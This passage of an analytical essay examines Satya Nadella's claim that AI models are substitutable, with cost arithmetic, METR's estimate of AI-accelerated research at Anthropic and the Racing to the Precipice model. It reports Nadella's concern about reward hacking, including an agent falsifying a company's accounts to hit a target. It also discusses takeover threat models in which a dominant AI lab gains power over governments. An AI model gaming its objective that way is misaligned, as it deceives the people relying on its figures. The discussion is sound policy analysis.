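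In an essay on June 14, Nadella warned of companies "ceding value to a few models that eat everything they see". Six weeks later he told investors that "every model is substitutable". In Millward's account, Nadella was describing a system Microsoft was building, which keeps a company's memory, data and scaffolding (the "harness") separate from any one model. He also had practical reasons for this separation, since a supplier might withdraw a model or the model might refuse to help in an emergency. But he told customers there was no reason to avoid large models.

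*The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (Nadella, December 6, 2026) gave a method for doing this. The economist George Stigler argued in 1961 that people should stop searching for information when another search would cost more than it is likely to bring. Nadella applied this idea to AI and asked "how much intelligence the task is worth".

Say a company processes 1,000 claims. A frontier model costs $1 a claim and gets 96% right, while a small model costs 5 cents a claim and gets 95% right. The frontier model costs $950 more and avoids ten mistakes. Avoiding them saves only $200 if each mistake costs $20, so the small model is the better choice. At $200 a mistake, the saving is $2,000 and the frontier model is worth its price.

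Nadella's example was a system for processing trade claims that Unilever, the consumer goods company, built with Microsoft. They began with a frontier model, wrote a test for the job and collected data from the work. Then they tuned open-weight models until these did about as well on the test "at a fraction of the cost", though he gave no figure. In June he had told Stratechery of a similar case at Land O'Lakes, the food company, where a model with 5 billion parameters replaced one with 500 billion, with the same outcome.

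These are the best examples so far of the substitution he predicted in 2025, though both come from the company selling the service. Frontier models also still do important work in them. Nadella advises starting each project with the most capable model available and then continuing to use it for the hard cases. The makers of frontier models could lose most routine tasks and still be paid very well for the rest.

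### Did he change his mind?

The June warning can be read as a retreat from Nadella's position in 2025, when he expected competition between models to leave "enough room" for others to build on top. If models were interchangeable, they couldn't "eat" anybody's value, because a customer who was losing out would switch to another. By June 2026 he had watched Anthropic's model upend a market that Microsoft had led, and he was describing the danger that Dwarkesh Patel had raised with him seven months earlier.

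The warning can also be read as Nadella's old forecast, with its conditions now presented as steps for companies to take. He had always made an exception for a model far ahead of the others and for one that kept learning from everybody's work. "A few models" is still more than one, and he had allowed for a few closed models in February 2025. The word "cede" also implies that companies could have kept the value. In the Stratechery interview, he said they could keep it by writing private tests, keeping the data from their own work, and letting models compete on them. On this reading, the July statement that "every model is substitutable" describes what a company gets if it takes those steps.

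The second reading fits his words better, but it makes the claim weaker. In February 2025 he stated as fact that corporations "will want multiple suppliers". In 2026 he was urging them to use several, which, judging by the Azure data, many were apparently not yet doing. A forecast that comes true only if customers follow advice is also hard to prove wrong, since any failure can be blamed on the customers. Microsoft also sells the tools for following that advice. Nadella agreed with Stratechery that the deepest kind of customization was possible only with Microsoft's own models, so a company could end up depending on Microsoft instead of OpenAI or Anthropic.

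### Verdicts on the four measures

Judged by price, Nadella's stronger 2024 claim that models become commodities is right about abilities that were new a year or two ago, but so far wrong about the best models. The evidence on substitution supports his forecast of several suppliers, but not the idea that customers treat them as interchangeable. Most companies in the Azure data relied on one model, and customers who switched mostly chose among a handful of closed models.

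In the spring of 2026, the gap between models was small enough to meet Nadella's condition easily. By November this was less clear, at least for long and difficult work, although one table from the leading company is weak evidence of a lasting lead. Whether model makers can profit is the least settled question. Anthropic's revenue shows that they can charge for their work, but one profitable quarter out of three doesn't show that they can keep much of the money. So far, computing costs have threatened Anthropic's profit more than cheap copies have.

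## 2025 and 2026: does the claim answer the argument that the first to AGI wins everything?

In a market with several healthy suppliers, a company that comes second can still make a good living, so there seems to be little reason to race. But people who worry about a race to AGI are mostly not worried about who sells the most. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. One developer will reach AGI before the others.
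2. It can use its AGI to build better AI, so its rivals fall further behind instead of catching up.
3. A large enough lead in AI brings power over everybody else, including states.
4. Each contender would much rather hold that power than see a rival hold it.
5. So each contender should hurry, even if that means taking more risks.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of power a "decisive strategic advantage": a project's lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He thought one project was more likely to gain it if AI went from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, because rivals would have little time to respond. He described this as a danger and did not advise anyone to race.

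### Sales, capability and power

The argument moves between three kinds of lead. A company leads in sales if customers buy more from it, in capability if its AI can do things that rivals' AI can't, and in power if it can force rivals or states to do what it wants. A lead of one kind often comes without the others. A popular app can keep its users for years after a competitor builds a better one. The United States had a very large lead in capability from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

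The evidence that AI has several suppliers is direct evidence only about sales. It is also indirect evidence about capability, since customers would be unlikely to spread their spending if one model were far better at everything. But it covers only the models that are for sale. A lab can keep its best model for its own research, and a lab that expected a decisive lead would have good reason to, because competitors can learn from the answers of any model they can use. The market could then look competitive until one lab's lead made it irrelevant.

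Nadella therefore needs another reason to think that a lead in capability won't last or won't turn into power. Patel pressed him for one in both interviews.

### "Game set match"

In November 2025 Patel argued that continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from its work after release, could produce a single winner. People learn on the job, and he said Nadella himself was valuable because of his thirty years of experience at Microsoft. Patel imagined a model that could also learn this way, with copies working throughout the economy. One copy might learn to audit a bank while another learned to plan a hospital's shifts. Unlike people, the copies could pool what they learned in one model, which would learn "how to do every single job in the economy". Patel said the feedback almost looked like an intelligence explosion. Nadella's usual remedy, replacing one model with another, would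 help less because the other models wouldn't know the jobs.

Nadella agreed that if only one model was broadly deployed, saw all the data and learned continuously, "that's game set match and you shut shop", but he didn't expect this to happen. Several models were competing in coding, and he thought that any one model's dominance was shrinking by the day. He compared models to databases, where people always ask whether one can be used everywhere, but companies keep using several types. He did expect continual learning to produce some network effects, which he called "data liquidity", but he didn't think they would appear in every domain, every country or every customer segment, or in all categories at the same time.

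He added that a model maker can't own every category. If it wants other software companies to build on its model, it has to leave some categories to them. He expected this to push the industry towards specialization.

The database comparison doesn't address Patel's worry that a model could get better at one company's work by learning from another's. Databases don't improve this way. The coding market of 2025 also can't show what happens once models learn continually, because its models did not yet do so.

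Nadella's better point is that pooling lessons from different customers might fail. Banks and hospitals may forbid a supplier to train on their records, governments may insist on a local model, and a lesson about Brazilian tax law may be useless for repairing engines. Suppose one model does 60% of the world's AI work and another does 40%. If lessons carry over between fields, the first improves faster at everything and its share grows, but otherwise the second can remain the best in the fields it serves. Nobody knows yet how much lessons carry over.

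### One permissive country

Nine months earlier, in *Satya Nadella — Microsoft’s AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*, Patel had asked whether Nadella expected superhuman intelligence in his time as chief executive. Nadella answered that the legal system is based on humans owning property, having rights and being liable for harm, and that nobody can deploy a powerful AI today unless some person answers for it. He said a takeoff, in which AI rapidly goes far beyond human ability, might be a real problem, but before that "the real problem will be in the courts", because no society would accept "AI did that" as an excuse.

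Patel replied that one of the world's many societies might have a more accommodating legal system, and added, "It doesn't have to happen in America, right?" Nadella agreed that there would be rogue states and criminals, but said the world does not tolerate them and makes them face consequences.

Patel's argument was stronger. If a takeoff brings lasting power, it only has to happen in one permissive country. Other countries can deter that country only while they are stronger, and a decisive strategic advantage would mean they no longer are. The same problem applies to Nadella's expectation that governments will step in. Liability also does little to restrain a lab that runs AI researchers inside its own data centers, because this work doesn't put customers at risk until something goes badly wrong. The courts are more likely to slow down AI in banks and hospitals. That supports Nadella's view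 that no model will take every job at once, but a company could be slow to enter hospitals and still pull far ahead in AI research.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence on this route comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

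Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in computing did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so if the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 without AI's help. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

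The estimate is shaky, though. METR's main calculation gave 1.9 times the old pace, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

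In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

A lab's pace could double even if its AI couldn't do the research alone. The AI might write the code and run the experiments while people still supplied most of the ideas. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and as Lorica noted, it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. If people are still needed, the race argument is weaker, because a lead that depends on people is easier to lose when they can take jobs elsewhere.

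METR's assessment also covers only Anthropic. If AI speeds up every leading lab by the same amount, their order need not change, so we can't judge from Anthropic's pace alone whether its lead is growing.

### What a constant delay can hide

The gap in ability between labs can grow even if their order and the delay between them stay the same, just as it can between closed and open-weight models. METR measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with 50% reliability. In November 2026, it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its test tasks, which mostly involve software.

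A rival six months behind is then 1.67 doublings behind, or a factor of about 3.2. If the leader's model can handle a 30-hour task, the rival's can handle one of about nine and a half hours. If AI speeds up research until task length doubles every 1.8 months, the same six months is 3.33 doublings, or a factor of about 10, and the rival's model can handle only a three-hour task.

| Doubling time | Rival's delay | Leader's task length | Rival's task length |
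|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 6 months | 30 hours | about 9.5 hours |
| 1.8 months | 6 months | 30 hours | about 3 hours |

Most paid work might consist of tasks that take under three hours. If so, the two companies' sales would look competitive even if only the leader could run a week-long research project.

The length of the tasks a model can complete is only a rough guide to its power. A rival whose model is limited to three-hour tasks can split a longer job into parts, have people check the work, or run more copies of the model. The kind of advantage Bostrom describes would also take much more than the ability to do longer software tasks.

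Several things could also shorten the delay. Competitors can train on the leader's answers, but only if the leader sells access. Methods can leak. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks its rivals could use what it knows. Competitors can also hire the leader's staff. In the November 2025 interview, Dylan Patel said that Anthropic had hired a whole reasoning team away from Google and that Meta had taken another. In the same interview, Nadella warned that a data center built around one kind of model is "one tweak away" from a breakthrough that makes its network design useless, which could hurt the leader as easily as its competitors.

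Diminishing returns would also support Nadella's claim. METR's Thomas Kwa has considered how much work other than coding slows researchers down. If coding takes half their time and the other half can't go any faster, even instant coding could only double their output. The leader would reach that limit first, and the others would then catch up. But AI may learn to do the other half too, and Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his modeling.

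None of these checks is certain to work in time. A follower may copy a method but lack the computing power to run as many AI researchers as the leader. The forces Nadella relies on could easily keep several companies selling models with last year's abilities while one lab increases its lead in the newest ones.

### Would several winners be safer?

If Nadella is right, the most obvious benefit is that a lab can come second and still make good money. A lab that expects this has less reason to skip a month of safety testing. Customers can also leave a careless supplier, and a government can shut down one company's model without losing all access to AI.

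But close competition makes it harder for developers to pause. A developer three years ahead can stop for six months to fix a problem and keep its lead, but one six weeks ahead can't. Dangerous abilities also spread faster when many developers can supply them. A developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. If each of five developers has an independent 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, the chance that at least one will is nearly 10%.

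Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) put the first two of these effects into one model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 minus their "enmity", a measure of how much they mind losing to it. Enmity ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad for them as a disaster.

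Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader 0.2 ahead and an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, the follower can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from letting it win. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety just below 0.2, and could then expect slightly less than 0.2. So it stays behind. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could expect 0.3 by staying behind and nearly 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. The most safety the leader can afford is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

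| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |

A market with room for several winners, as Nadella forecasts, lowers the enmity but also means the leader isn't far ahead. If the enmity and the lead both halve, the chance of disaster doesn't change.

The paper finds that more enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and that extra teams usually do too. When the teams know each other's skill, extra teams tend to shrink the leader's margin. If skill is spread evenly over a range, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five. But extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners.

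The model assumes that one team wins, which Nadella disputes, and its numbers aren't estimates of anything real. It still shows that having several strong competitors isn't enough for safety, which also depends on how much each would mind losing. Labs or governments that believe the race argument would mind very much.

### Stopping for bugs

By September 2026 the industry was openly discussing whether to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed him. Nadella supported one of the proposals, to put outside evaluators inside the labs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026).

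He explained his view on the All-In podcast, which 林 (2026) published in Chinese translation in *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权*. Asked whether frontier labs really needed to slow down, he said it mattered most to spread the technology widely, with open and closed models competing. But he took the safety problems seriously. Some were ordinary mistakes, such as a leaked password or missing monitoring, while others were new, such as reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds an unintended way to score well. He worried that an agent told to improve a company's working capital might falsify the accounts, and he admitted that researchers don't yet fully understand this behavior.

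Nadella compared the situation to a database bug. If software is losing customers' data, engineers stop and fix it before going on. He thought the labs calling for a slowdown might have seen bugs that serious, in which case they should hold the release and fix them. He therefore supported independent testing and pauses for particular faults, but not a general halt. In a memo to staff that week, reported in IT之家's *微软CEO纳德拉发布警告* (2026), he said companies should take as much time as the risks require, because otherwise they would lose their permission to operate.

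That is sensible advice in the market Nadella describes, where a company that delays a release by three months loses some sales. If the race argument is right, the company might lose everything by waiting three months, so it will be under great pressure to decide that the bug isn't so serious. The threat of losing permission to operate also works only while somebody is strong enough to take that permission away.

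### "AGI-pilled"

Nadella had long been unenthusiastic about AGI. In February 2025 he told Patel that cognitive work isn't a fixed list of tasks, and that whenever AI took over one kind, people would move on to another. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, took his answers to mean that he didn't expect AGI any time soon. In November 2025 he said AI might be the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution. He added that the Industrial Revolution took about 70 years to show up in economic growth, and that he hoped AI might compress such a change into 20 or 25 years.

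A year later he told reporters, "I am AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. He qualified this in the same sentence, saying he was AGI-pilled "in the sense that at an economy level" he was asking how politics and the economy would be organized around AGI. He gave no date for its arrival. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) quotes The Verge's report of these remarks.

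Nadella did describe what would happen if one model became a monopoly. He said it could become a healthcare company or a bank, and could "take over the government." If there were only one firm, he said, "then it's over, right? For all of us." He asked what would be left for companies to do "if intelligence has network effects" and the model learns everything it sees. Patel had raised this possibility a year earlier, and Nadella had repeatedly answered, "I don't think so."

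He was answering a question about Anthropic's new office products, which compete with Microsoft's, so he had a commercial reason to warn against a monopoly. He didn't say a monopoly was likely, and he was still urging companies not to depend on a single model. But he had now accepted the part of the race argument that evidence about market shares can't rebut, that a single dominant model could bring power over governments as well as profits. He concluded that the technology should spread as widely as possible, though someone else with the same fear might decide to try to build the dominant model first.
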